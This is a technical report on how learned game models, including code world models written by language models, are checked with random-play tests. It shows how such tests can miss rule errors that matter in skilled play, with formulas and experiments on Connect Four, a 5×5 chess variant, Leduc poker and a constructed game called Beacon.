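# Checking Learned Models in the States That Skilled Play Reaches

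## How a learned model is accepted before a planner uses it

A world model is a program or neural network that predicts what each action does in an environment. It predicts the next state, which actions are then legal, whether the game has ended and who has won. Programmers write some of these models by hand, like the rules engine in a chess program. A learned model instead comes from data or a written description, so it can contain mistakes that its developers don't know about. Those mistakes matter when a planner relies on the model, because a planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by trying them in the model before taking any in the real environment. Developers therefore run an acceptance test first, which usually compares the model's predictions with recordings of the real environment.

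Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all the parts. The true game has nine squares and eight winning lines. The learned model is a copy of that game, and its predictions can be checked against the original. A copy that a language model has written as executable code is called a code world model, and *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) includes one for tic-tac-toe. It stores the board as a list of nine cells. One function takes a move such as x(0,0), writes the mark into the matching cell, compares the board with a list of eight lines, and passes the turn unless someone has won or the board is full. Other functions list the legal moves and give the rewards, 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The planner calls these functions during its search to predict what each move would lead to, and uses the true game only when it plays the move it has chosen.

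### Monte Carlo tree search

The planner in most of this work is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible positions from the current one, a simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps, in the description given by *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015). Selection walks down the tree built so far until it reaches the edge. Expansion adds one untried position there. A playout finishes the game from that position with random moves. The result then travels back up the path and updates the average score and the visit count of every position on it. Most programs do the selecting with a rule named UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which takes the action a in state s with the largest value of

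Q(s,a) + c · √( log N(s) / N(s,a) )

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the action so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the action has been tried there, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The search spends most of its simulations on moves that have done well and occasionally retries the others. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) restates the known guarantee for this rule: as the number of simulations grows, the chance of choosing a suboptimal move falls toward zero. But the guarantee applies to the game being simulated. If a learned model has a rule wrong, more search brings the planner closer to the best move under that wrong rule, which may not be the best move in the real game.

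### Five random games and a page of rules

Dainese and colleagues presented code world models as a general framework for single-agent environments in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind later extended the idea to two-player games. Their co-author Carter Wendelken explained in a talk, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), that a user might invent a game on the spot and want the system to play it. No rules engine exists for such a game, and a language model that picks moves directly tends to make illegal ones.

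The agent first plays five complete games with random moves and records the state, observations, legal actions and rewards at every step. A language model, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the rules in plain English, the recorded games, and a list of the functions its program must contain. It writes the program in Python.

The acceptance test then runs one unit test for each recorded transition, meaning a move with the states before and after it. Each unit test calls the new program's functions on the recorded state and compares the next state, observations, rewards and legal moves they return with the record. A crash counts as a failure. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and writes a corrected version. This repeats until every test passes or the budget of language-model calls runs out.

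Lehrach and colleagues tried two ways of running this refinement. The first is a single long conversation in which each failure prompts the next attempt. The second keeps many versions of the program in a tree and chooses which to repair next by Thompson sampling, a randomised rule that here favours versions that pass many tests or have had few repairs. Both worked well on the fully visible games. They kept the second for the rest of the study because it can go back to an earlier version, which they expected to help in harder games. It took an average of 2 calls each for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, 5.2 for a 5×5 chess variant with invented pieces, and 16.8 for backgammon. The single conversation took fewer for the last two, 4.2 and 13.2.

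In card games, the planner cannot see the opponent's hand, so it needs another function to guess states that fit what it has observed. The language model writes this function too, and similar unit tests check it. For these games, Lehrach and colleagues also added a tournament in which agents built from five finished models play one another, and agents that score clearly below the best are eliminated. The matches run on one of the learned models instead of the real game, so the tournament doesn't use the true rules either.

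The resulting agent ran 1,000 simulations before each move. It was tested on ten games, four of them invented for the study. It beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in every game except Hand of War, one of the invented card games.

Much of that margin came from forfeits, which happen when a player fails to produce a legal move. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of the 200 games of the chess variant. In Connect Four, the planner won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit, so its wins there came almost entirely from search. Gin rummy is unusual among the nine because its model used up all 500 calls without passing the test. The agent still came out ahead there because Gemini forfeited almost every game.

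A better opponent for judging the model is the same planner searching with the true rules, because the two players then differ only in the model. Lehrach and colleagues describe these two players as similarly good at the five fully visible games. Their detailed results support this in four of the games, but in backgammon the agent with the learned model lost 92 of 100 games when it moved first and 93 of 100 when it moved second. It is unclear from the scores whether a model error caused those losses.

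The general procedure is easy to repeat. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) applied it to tic-tac-toe and Connect Four with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-nano. All four programs, one for each model and game, passed on the first attempt. In Connect Four, a planner using GPT-5.4-mini's program won 29 of 30 games against the same language model choosing its own moves. The whole run cost about 14 cents.

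### What a score of 1.0 asserts

Transition accuracy decides whether a learned model is accepted. Lehrach and colleagues define it as the share of unit tests that the program passes, while Aguilar Martín defines it as the share of recorded triples (state, action, next state) on which the program and the referee agree. The two definitions compare slightly different things, but under both, a score of 1.0 means that the model made no mistakes on the transitions in the sample. It does not show whether the model is correct on any other transition.

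A tic-tac-toe game lasts at most nine moves, so five games give at most 45 transitions. Aguilar Martín counted every transition that legal play can produce and found 16,167. A model that scores 1.0 on five games has therefore been tested on less than 0.3 percent of them.

Suppose the program's list of winning lines left out one diagonal. The program would go wrong only in games won on that diagonal alone, because it would end every other game at the right move and name the right winner. Enumerating all the orders in which random players can fill the board shows that exactly 2 in 15 random games end this way. A test of five random games therefore has about a 49 percent chance of including none of them, in which case the broken program scores 1.0. A planner using it would not detect the threat when an opponent has two marks on the diagonal and the third square is open.

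A language model that has read the rules of tic-tac-toe is very unlikely to leave out a diagonal win, but that doesn't show that the test would catch the omission. Aguilar Martín concludes that the language models almost certainly recalled the rules of the two familiar games rather than working them out from the recorded games, because the programs needed no corrections. The test therefore confirmed programs that were correct for another reason. The same reassurance may not apply to an invented game, or to a rule that the written description omits.

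A score of 1.0 is also a training score. The language model repaired its program against the very transitions that later certify it, so some of the agreement may come from fitting the sample. Lehrach and colleagues checked for this afterwards on 10,000 transitions drawn from 100 new games. The results were as follows, with refinement by tree search:

| Game | Accuracy on the five training games | Accuracy on the new games |
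|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (6×6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generalized chess (5×5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Backgammon | 1.0 | 0.9993 |
| Quadranto | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leduc poker | 1.0 | 0.9977 |
| Bargaining | 1.0 | 0.9827 |
| Hand of War | 1.0 | 0.9814 |
| Gin rummy | 0.7816 | 0.7455 |

Scores fall short of perfect mostly in the last five rows, which are the games with hidden information. Kevin Murphy, another co-author, notes the same pattern in the slides *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (2026), saying that overfitting "starts to be an issue" with these games. In the new games, each player was randomly chosen to be either a random mover or a tree search on the true rules, so some of the states came from strong play. However, the table gives one average over both kinds, and this second measurement was not used to decide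 whether to accept a model.

### Random play, reference players and reach

In this report, random play means choosing uniformly among the legal actions at every step. It is a sensible way to gather data about an unfamiliar game because it takes very little effort and requires no knowledge of which moves are good. But it visits states in different proportions than skilled play does. A random player is no more likely to choose a winning move than any other legal move, and it rarely keeps a sound position for long.

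A planner calls the model on different states from those in the acceptance test. With 1,000 simulations before every move, it makes far more calls, or queries, in one game than the acceptance test made in five, and its selection rule steers them toward play that looks strong in the model. The playouts at the end of each simulation are random, so some of the states the search looks at do resemble the test data, but the playouts start from positions the search has already chosen. Most queries concern states that never appear on the real board.

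To compare where different players go, it helps to have someone standing in for skilled play. A reference player is a planner that searches the true rules. It is strong, but nobody has proved it optimal; Aguilar Martín, who works with 200 to 600 simulations per move, says plainly that his "competent play" is a heuristic proxy and not an equilibrium strategy. The reach probability of a set of states E under a player σ is then

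μ_σ(E) = Pr[ a game played by σ enters E at least once ].

It counts games and not visits, so a game that enters E ten times adds no more than a game that enters it once.

Let E be the set of positions in which a player has just won on one particular diagonal and no other line. Random play reaches E with probability 2/15, by the count above. Good play almost never reaches it. When Lehrach and colleagues set their agent against tree search on the true rules, every game of tic-tac-toe ended in a draw. Good players still examine these positions in their search, which is how they avoid the ones they would lose. So a state can affect a planner's choices without ever occurring in its games. In tic-tac-toe, random play reaches states that skilled play does not, which is harmless for a test built on random games. Such a test is unreliable when skilled play often reaches states that random play rarely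 does.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests each program with both random games and short scenarios. The 100 random games per program check only that it is consistent with itself: the same action from the same state gives the same result, a game in progress offers at least one legal move, and nothing crashes. The scenarios, about five per game, check the rules. A stronger language model writes them from the rule text to target cases such as wins, draw limits and illegal moves.

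Systems for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, check their models against their own experience instead. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) must reproduce the recordings of its earlier attempts. While carrying out a plan, it also compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first mismatch. *Tycho* (2026) explicitly separates verification, which replays past interactions, from planning, which searches the program for a sequence of actions that would complete the level. Purposeful attempts probably come closer than random moves to the states that matter for planning, but they cover only states the agent has already visited, and a plan usually leads to new ones.

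Passing the test shows that a model is good enough to plan with only if the sampled games expose every error that could change a planner's move for the worse. The written rules and the language model's knowledge make many such errors unlikely, which may be why the procedure works as well as it does on familiar games. Sampling adds a guarantee only for the states it visits, and Aguilar Martín has built a game in which a model scores 1.0 and its planner still loses more often than it should.

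## Regions that skilled play reaches and random play misses

For a model to score 1.0 and still lose, its mistakes must lie in states that the sampled games seldom enter and that a good player depends on. Reach probabilities give a way to look for such states. The reach ratio of a region E compares the reference player with random play:

reach ratio of E = μ_skilled(E) / μ_random(E)

The ratio divides the probability of reaching E in games between reference players by the same probability in games between random players. Reference players are likely to reach a skill-reachable region, while random players very rarely do. Reference players reach tic-tac-toe wins on one particular diagonal far less often than random players do, so the ratio for those wins is close to zero.

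How small the denominator μ_random(E) must be for a test to miss E depends on the number of games N in the test. On average, N random games include N · μ_random(E) games that enter E. If random play enters a region once in 1,000 games, a five-game test will almost always miss it, while a test of 10,000 games will enter it about ten times on average. Aguilar Martín puts the boundary between regions a test is likely to miss and regions it is likely to enter at roughly 1/N. If skilled play enters a region in most of its games, the reach ratio has to be around N or higher before N random games are likely to miss it.

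An error in a learned model is dangerous when random play rarely reaches the states where it occurs, skilled play often reaches them, and the error changes who wins. Rarity under random play is not enough, since skilled players may avoid the same states. If random play constantly triggers a rule that decides games, the test will expose a model that lacks it. A high ratio of skilled reach to random reach is also different from depth, the number of moves that lead to a state, because careless players sometimes go deeper than good ones.

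### The largest possible ratio

Random play never rules a state out completely, because it gives every legal move some chance. Suppose that no position offers more than b legal moves and that players make at most d moves before a game enters E. Take one sequence of moves that leads there. Random players choose each move in it with probability at least 1/b, so they play the whole sequence with probability at least 1/b^d. Skilled players can do no better than play it every time. Dice and card deals have the same odds for both. Adding up all the sequences that enter E gives

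μ_skilled(E) ≤ b^d · μ_random(E),

so the reach ratio is at most b^d. For Connect Four, with seven columns and 42 squares, that limit is 7^42, or about 3 × 10^35. A large ratio therefore needs depth or many choices, but a game can have plenty of both without any important region coming near the limit.

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, uses a closely related ratio. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the single-policy concentrability coefficient as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often the data contain it. The coefficient is infinite if the data omit any pair the best policy visits, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the data alone then cannot support consistent improvement. If the data come from random play,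 the coefficient is finite but may be enormous.

The coefficient also depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance, so it cannot be computed exactly from the data. The reach ratio uses a reference player instead. Anyone with the true rules can estimate it by playing games with the reference player and games with random moves, then counting how many of each enter the region. The count is uninformative when random play reaches the region so rarely that no sampled random game enters it.

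### Six added rules

Aguilar Martín looked for a dangerous rule by adding five new rules to Connect Four and one to army5x5a, the 5×5 chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues invented. He measured the share of random games that each rule decided. He then compared two tree searches on the true game, one whose model included the rule and one whose model left it out.

| Game | Added rule | Random games it decides | Effect of not knowing it |
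|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Last player to place a mark on a full board wins | 0% | None |
| Connect Four | Four in a row in a corner is "poison" | 3% | Weak |
| Connect Four | Filling the top of the centre column wins | 12% | Strong |
| Connect Four | Three in a vertical row in the centre wins | 23% | Strong |
| Connect Four | A 2×2 square wins | 38% | Strong |
| army5x5a | An infantry breakthrough wins | 75% | Strong |

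Every rule with a strong effect decided at least 12 percent of random games. The two rarer rules made little or no difference to the planner. Aguilar Martín concludes that random play also reached everything a planner could force in these games, and that Connect Four has no rule that is both rare and consequential.

A likely reason is that every move in Connect Four fills a square permanently, so experts and random players both move toward a full board. A pattern such as a 2×2 square also needs so few marks that it often appears by accident. The same explanation fits 6×6 tic-tac-toe and Trike, a game in which players place discs and move a shared pawn onto them. Players of both games also fill cells permanently, and Aguilar Martín found no comparable difference in length between random and skilled games in either.

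The five rules all concern simple patterns, so they cannot show whether random play would miss other kinds of rules in Connect Four. A rule could apply to one exact position 12 moves into an opening that strong players always follow. Random players would follow that sequence about once in 14 billion (7^12) games, so the rule would come up rarely in random play and constantly in skilled play. That would be a strange rule to put in a game, but because it is possible, the probe supports only the narrower conclusion that the kinds of rules people usually write for Connect Four tend to come up in random games.

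### A chess variant that careful players prolong

Skilled and random games differ more when pieces can move back and forth. In army5x5a, each side has a general, infantry and cavalry, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. The general moves one square along a row or column, or two squares sideways. Infantry moves one or two squares forward, one square diagonally forward, or one square back. Cavalry jumps three squares forward or sideways, or in an L shape.

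Each cavalry jump covers three steps toward the far corner of the board, and only eight steps separate opposite corners, so a cavalry piece can move at most twice. Generals and infantry can move back and forth indefinitely, and Lehrach and colleagues also let a player pass, so two careful players may never finish. In Aguilar Martín's version, the game stops after 100 combined moves and is a draw if both generals are alive.

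He found that 43 percent of games between skilled players reached this cap, against 3 percent of games between random players. Skilled games averaged 52 moves and random games 32. Most skilled games were either quick wins or long manoeuvres that ran to the cap, so their average does not describe a typical game.

Aguilar Martín then added one rule, which he named material-at-cap, that gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive. The rule applies in positions that skilled players reach and random players mostly do not. It also changes the value of earlier decisions, because a player who is a piece behind could hold out for a draw in the original game but now loses at the cap.

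In a second measurement, Aguilar Martín varied the cap to see how the region depends on it, playing 120 games of each kind at every setting. The skilled players used 300 simulations per move. The last column gives the ratio of the two shares.

| Cap (moves) | Skilled games that reach it | Random games that reach it | Reach ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.3% | 44.2% | 0.4 |
| 60 | 24.2% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
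| 100 | 27.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 |

With a cap of 30, random players reach the rule more often than skilled players do, so an ordinary test would catch a model that lacks it. Raising the cap cuts the random share by a factor of more than six but barely changes the skilled share, so the same test becomes more likely to miss an error that still matters in skilled play.

The 27.5 percent here is well below the 43 percent in the first measurement, so the ratio of the skilled rate to the random rate is uncertain. In the largest random sample, 5.2 percent of 3,000 games reached the 100-move cap, which puts the ratio between about 5 and 8. A gap that size is a problem for a test of five or forty games, but much less of one for a test of thousands.

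The region where a correct model differs from one without the rule is smaller still, because a game that reaches the cap with equal pieces is a draw in both. Of the 3,000 random games, 76 reached the cap with unequal pieces, so the rule's rarity is r = 0.0253, or about one random game in 40. No player can enter a region in more than 100 percent of games, so this region's reach ratio is at most 1/r, or about 40.

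The ratio's actual value is harder to establish. Aguilar Martín states that the rule decides roughly half of skilled games, which would make the ratio about 20. But the rule can decide only games that reach the cap, and in each of his measurements fewer than half of the skilled games did. He also notes that two equally good searchers tend to keep their pieces level. The game lengths are therefore stronger evidence than the one-half figure that the region is skill-reachable.

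States at the cap with unequal pieces make up less than 1 percent of the states that the players visit, because only the end of a long game is in the region. The definition counts games instead of visits because an error in one state out of a hundred barely changes an average over states, yet that state may determine the result.

### Beacon

A much larger ratio occurs in Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín constructed for the purpose. Each of two players receives a hidden type, 0 or 1, at random, and knows only their own. The players take turns choosing 0 or 1 for T rounds. Only one choice is safe each time, and the other loses immediately. The safe choice is

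a = (k + t) mod 2,

where t is the player's own type and k is the number of safe steps that player has already taken. A player of type 1 must therefore play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and a player of type 0 must play 0, 1, 0, 1.

If both players survive all T rounds, each guesses the other's type. A correct guess scores one point, the higher score wins, and equal scores draw. Since k is zero at the start, each player's first move equals their type, so anyone who watched the game can easily guess correctly. Two players who infer correctly always draw. A player whose model gets the opponent's type wrong only in the final round loses every game against a correct opponent.

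Let E be the final round. Skilled players know the safe choice and always get there, so μ_skilled(E) = 1. A random player picks the safe choice half the time and must do so T times in a row, and the opponent must do the same. Hence

μ_random(E) = (1/2)^T · (1/2)^T = (1/2)^(2T).

With T = 8 this is 2^−16, or one game in 65,536, and the reach ratio is 65,536. That equals the general limit b^d for two choices over 16 moves, so the limit cannot be lowered for games of this shape. A random game of Beacon lasts two moves on average.

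Researchers have long used this kind of arithmetic to study exploration. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a grid in which an agent descends one row per step and moves left or right. The agent reaches a chest only by making N correct choices in a row, which a random policy does with probability (1/2)^N. The grid in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) has ten rows, so a random policy succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. In Beacon, the same odds apply to a test that has to find an error rather than to an agent that has to find a reward.

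This effect can occur even when a wrong move doesn't end the game. *Space-sampled Value Decay* also uses RiverSwim, a chain of six states in a river that flows left. Swimming left always succeeds, but swimming right succeeds with a probability of 0.35 from most states, and otherwise the swimmer stays in place or drifts back. An agent that mostly swims left and only occasionally right almost never reaches the far right end. Each wrong move sets the agent back, which may be closer to what happens in longer practical tasks than Beacon's instant loss.

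Beacon proves that the limit is attainable, but it is too simple to show how often such regions occur in ordinary games. Aguilar Martín calls it strategically trivial. In army5x5a, a game with real strategy, the ratios are 5 to 8, about four orders of magnitude lower than Beacon's.

### Long games that skilled players avoid

Poker seems a natural place to find another such region, because a random player seldom completes a long exchange of raises. Leduc poker is a small two-player version with a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player receives one private card and bets, a public card appears, and the players bet again. A player whose private card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins. Players may fold, call or raise, and the usual rules allow two raises per round.

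Aguilar Martín raised that cap to four and then six, which lengthened the longest possible betting sequences. He then compared the situations that random and skilled players encountered. The table counts information sets, which are groups of situations that a player can't tell apart from the cards and bets they have seen. The number in brackets is the greatest depth reached.

| Raises allowed per round | Information sets in random games | Information sets in skilled games | Skilled visits to sets that random play missed |
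|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 574 (8) | 120 (6) | 0 of 418 |
| 4 | 1,090 (11) | 128 (7) | 0 of 400 |
| 6 | 1,210 (12) | 127 (9) | 5 of 396 |

Increasing the cap from two to six more than doubled the number of situations in random games but barely changed it in skilled games. Random players also went deeper than skilled players at every cap. Long betting sequences come from repeated raising, and a skilled player with a weak hand folds or calls before the sequence gets long. The deepest situations are therefore rare and hard to cover, but skilled players don't rely on them.

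The five visits at a cap of six are a small exception, about 1.3 percent of skilled visits. Aguilar Martín judges this too little to produce a measurable loss, although he did not play a match to check. The skilled player was a search program, which can play poker badly in systematic ways. For standard two-raise Leduc poker, Aguilar Martín therefore repeated the check with an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain much by deviating. The situations that a test of 8,000 random games would be expected to miss account for only 0.013 percent of the decisions in equilibrium play, so the conclusion for this game does not depend on the search program.

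Some card games outside poker show even more clearly that longer games need not be more skilled. *Valet* (2026), a testbed of traditional card games, includes Rummy and Skitgubbe, in which random agents play unusually long games. Both games offer many moves that change little, and random agents choose them more often than people do. Good Rummy play consists partly of avoiding such moves. A test that collected the deepest states from these random games would mostly collect states reached by making them.

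### Whether an error can stay in one region

All of this assumes that a model can be wrong in one region and right everywhere else. A code world model can easily be wrong in this way. The material-at-cap rule is a single condition at the end of the game, and a program that leaves it out still predicts every earlier move correctly. Board positions are also separate points, so a wrong prediction for one doesn't constrain the prediction for the next.

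For a smooth model of a continuous environment, such as a simulated vehicle, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a minimum size for the region where a large error occurs. The proof uses the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the prediction can change per unit of change in the input.

Suppose the true environment and the learned model both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and their predictions differ by η at one point. Moving away from that point, each prediction can change at a rate of at most L, so the difference between them shrinks at a rate of at most 2L. Let ε be the largest difference that the test tolerates. The two predictions must then still differ by more than ε everywhere within the distance

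(η − ε) / 2L

of the point. Distance here means the largest difference in any single coordinate, so these points form a cube with sides of (η − ε)/L. If the state has d coordinates and the action has m, the region of visible error has a volume V of at least

V ≥ ((η − ε) / L)^(d+m).

Turned around, an error of size η that stays within a volume V requires

L ≥ (η − ε) / V^(1/(d+m)).

A cart described by its position and velocity, with one action, has d + m = 3. If the error is 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and the steepness is at most 3, the error must exceed the tolerance over a volume of at least 0.3³ = 0.027. A model would have to be ten times as steep to shrink this region to a thousandth of that volume. Near the edge of the permitted states, part of the cube falls outside. In a box-shaped space, this lowers the required steepness by at most a factor of two.

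A smooth model can still have a local error, but the error must take up the required volume. This limit does not apply where the environment itself jumps. In one of Aguilar Martín's simulators, a cart hits a wall and its velocity drops to zero at once, so no finite L describes the true motion at the wall. A program that omits the wall matches the simulator exactly until the cart gets there. A neural network trained without collisions may make a similar error at the wall, and it usually adds small errors elsewhere, since training rarely fits the ordinary motion exactly. The limit still applies to sharp bends without a jump, such as when a motor reaches its maximum force.

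A region's volume is also a poor guide to whether a test will find the error, because random play may seldom enter a large region. Aguilar Martín shows this by moving the wall. When it stood 2 units from the centre of the starting area, 32 percent of random runs hit it; at 10 units, 0.24 percent did. Skilled play does not reach the wall, because a planner that knows about it keeps away, but random play can miss it just as it misses regions in the board games. The same line of code was missing at every distance, yet the chance that one random run would reveal the error fell by a factor of more than 100.

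## How often a random test misses an error, and what the miss costs

The farther away that wall is, the more often a model that omits it passes a test made of random runs. To judge how serious this is, a developer needs to know the probability that a test of a given size misses the error and how much performance a planner then loses. Most of the direct evidence on both comes from three 2026 papers by Aguilar Martín, who built the games and simulators in them to show the effect. The papers establish that the failure can happen, but they provide little evidence of how common it is in games that weren't designed to show it.

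### The miss formula

Suppose a model omits one rule and predicts everything else correctly. Let r be the rule's rarity, the chance that one random game triggers it. A single game then leaves the error hidden with probability 1 − r. If a test plays N independent random games and rejects the model at the first wrong prediction, the model passes only when all N games miss the rule. The probabilities multiply:

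P(miss) = (1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN).

The approximation is close when r is small. It depends only on the product rN, so a rule that is twice as rare needs a test twice as large.

For the material-at-cap rule in army5x5a, r is 0.0253. Five random games, the number that Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss it 88 percent of the time, and forty games would miss it 36 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the miss probability must fall to 0.05:

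N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0253) ≈ 117 games.

For small r, the number of games required is close to 3/r. In Beacon with eight rounds, r is 1/65,536, so a 95 percent chance of catching the error takes about 196,000 games. The army5x5a figure is approximate because the estimate of r rests on only 76 games that the rule decided. A 95 percent interval for r runs from about 0.020 to 0.032, so the test needs between 94 and 147 games.

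N includes only fresh games, so repairing a program twenty times against the same recorded games doesn't increase N. If later games depend on earlier ones, for example because a tester steers toward unfamiliar positions, the formula becomes (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, where rᵢ is the chance that game i triggers the rule given that no earlier game did.

Aguilar Martín checked the formula on the simulated cart with 300 tests of 40 random runs each. With the wall 8 units away, the model without a wall passed 66.7 percent of the tests, and the formula predicts 66.2 percent. With the wall at 4 units, both figures were 0.3 percent. This agreement was expected, since the formula assumes only that the runs are independent, but it confirms that the model had no other error large enough for the test to detect.

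If a model lacks two rules, r is the chance that one run triggers at least one of them. Multiplying the two separate miss probabilities can give the wrong answer, because the two triggers may not be independent. Aguilar Martín found this in a simulator with two sticky patches. At some settings, a run that got stuck on the near patch never reached the far one, while at another setting the runs that reached the far patch had usually passed the near one.

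The formula also gives the error rates that a clean pass rules out. A model that would fail in more than a fraction r of random games passes all N games of a test with probability below (1 − r)^N. Setting this bound to 0.05 shows that a pass excludes, with 95 percent confidence, any error that appears in more than about 3/N of random games when N is large. Forty clean games exclude errors that appear in more than 7 percent of games, while five exclude only those that appear in more than 45 percent.

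### Expected harm

The play cost κ is the performance lost by planning with the learned model instead of the true rules. In a two-player game, it is a difference between two win rates, with a draw counting as half a win: the rate of a planner that uses the true rules, minus the rate of the same planner using the learned model, both against an opponent that uses the true rules. A model does this damage only if the test lets it through, so the expected harm is

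harm(N) = κ · (1 − r)^N.

Aguilar Martín calls this the danger law. Omitting a rule that decides many games does little expected harm if the rule comes up constantly in random play, because the test almost always catches the omission. Omitting a very rare rule does little harm if good players never encounter it. The formula assumes that the model has the error. If a language model would omit the rule in only one attempt in ten, the expected harm per attempt is a tenth of the value the formula gives.

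Changing the move cap in army5x5a can change r without changing the rule. Aguilar Martín played 3,000 random games at each cap to measure r, then multiplied each miss probability by 0.12, the harm a missed error does to play. Some of his results follow, with the harm converted to points lost per hundred games, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Cap (moves) | Rarity r | Chance that 40 games miss the rule | Points lost, N = 20 | Points lost, N = 40 | Points lost, N = 80 |
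|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.8% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.53% | 35.8% | 7.2 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 1.13% | 63.4% | 9.6 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 140 | 0.67% | 76.5% | 10.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |

With a test of 40 games, the harm is close to zero up to a cap of 60, then rises toward the full loss of 12 points in play. With a larger test, the harm still rises, but only for rarer rules.

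The table assumes the play cost is the same at every cap, which saves a great deal of computing because matches between searching players take much more of it than random games. Some evidence supports this assumption. Skilled players reached the cap about as often at 30 moves as at 100, and a separate measurement at a cap of 30 gave a play cost of 0.112. The last two rows extrapolate beyond those measurements. The table's play cost of 0.12 is also a round number from early runs. The largest experiment later gave 0.091, which would lower every harm in the table by about a quarter.

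### What the missing tiebreak cost

That experiment used army5x5a with the material-at-cap rule. One player searched a hand-written copy of the game that lacked the rule, and its opponent searched the true game. Both ran 600 simulations before each move, and they took turns starting. In the control matches, both players searched the true game. For each of 20 random seeds, Aguilar Martín played 120 games of each kind, for 4,800 games in total.

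The player without the rule had a win rate of 0.404 (95 percent interval 0.384 to 0.424), and the control had a win rate of 0.495 (0.475 to 0.515). The difference of 0.091 is the play cost, or about nine points per hundred games. Turning a draw into a loss lowers the score by only half a point, so on balance the missing rule may have changed the result of as many as 18 games in a hundred.

Games from the same seed may resemble one another, so he also compared the two kinds of match seed by seed, which gave an interval from 0.065 to 0.117. Two of the 20 seeds showed no loss, and the largest loss was 0.19. The estimated loss in play was 0.131 in an earlier run with five seeds, so the estimate fell as the sample grew but stayed well above zero.

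The two players differed in only one rule, so that difference caused the loss. The size of the loss depends on the opponent, which was an imperfect tree search. A stronger opponent might exploit the difference more, or might rarely let a game reach the cap.

### Programs written by a language model

A hand-written copy isolates the effect of omitting the rule, but it doesn't show that the usual procedure would produce such a model. Aguilar Martín therefore gave GPT-5.4-mini the rules of army5x5a without the tiebreak, and 40 random games played with it. He ran this with 20 seeds, allowing up to five rounds of correction for each.

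Nine of the 20 programs scored 1.0, and none of the 40 games in each of their samples ended on the tiebreak. Ten other samples did include a tiebreak, and all ten of those programs failed because a program that scores every capped game as a draw can't reproduce a recorded win. The remaining program also had no tiebreak in its sample, but it failed because it got the ordinary rules wrong. The tiebreak was therefore missing from ten samples, while the formula predicts about seven, a difference well within chance.

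The nine accepted programs had a win rate of 0.345 against a player using the true rules, compared with 0.499 in the matching control games. The drop was 0.154, with an interval from 0.135 to 0.173, and ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 across the nine programs. This is clearly more than the 0.091 drop that the rule causes by itself. Aguilar Martín attributes the rest to other imperfections in the generated code that the test also missed.

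As a control, he then gave the same language model the complete rules. All 20 programs passed, and their play cost was 0.024, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Most of the damage therefore came from the omission in the written rules, which the random games failed to reveal in nearly half the runs.

### Why a high average hides the error

Models without the tiebreak were right about at least 98 percent of the states that their own planners visited. Their measured accuracy was no lower on states visited by a planner using the true rules than on random games. Averaging over states makes the error look small because the tiebreak changes only the last position of a game that reaches the cap.

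Choosing better games doesn't solve this by itself. In a sample made up entirely of 100-move games that end on the tiebreak, a model without the rule mispredicts one transition per game, so it scores 99 percent and passes a test with a pass mark of 98 percent. When Aguilar Martín added games between skilled players to the data, about two of the new transitions involved the rule, and the score dropped only from 1.000 to 0.9996. A test that rejects a model after any mismatch would catch the error in that data.

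The strict test also rejects models whose errors are harmless. A neural network rarely matches a simulator exactly, so the tester has to allow some tolerance. In the cart experiments, Aguilar Martín counted a prediction as wrong if it was off by more than 0.01. A model with twice the true drag failed every test, yet a planner using it did exactly as well as one using the true dynamics. A model with 3 percent too much drag passed 99.7 percent of the tests and was equally harmless.

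Average prediction error can also mislead when errors are spread over the whole model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of the neural world model LeWorldModel, compares three trained versions on the same 50 episodes. For distant goals, the version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst planner. Three versions are a small sample, and they differed in how much past context they used, so prediction error may not explain the difference in planning.

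### Beacon loses every game

The army5x5a model gave up about nine points in a hundred games. In Beacon, an error in the belief function alone loses everything. This function works out the opponent's hidden type from the moves so far. Aguilar Martín wrote one that is correct until the final round and then returns the opposite type.

Aguilar Martín tested this function with eight rounds on 2,000 random games and found no mismatch in 8,156 checks. There were about four checks per game because most random games end after a move or two. None of the games reached the final round. By the formula, the chance that none would is 97 percent.

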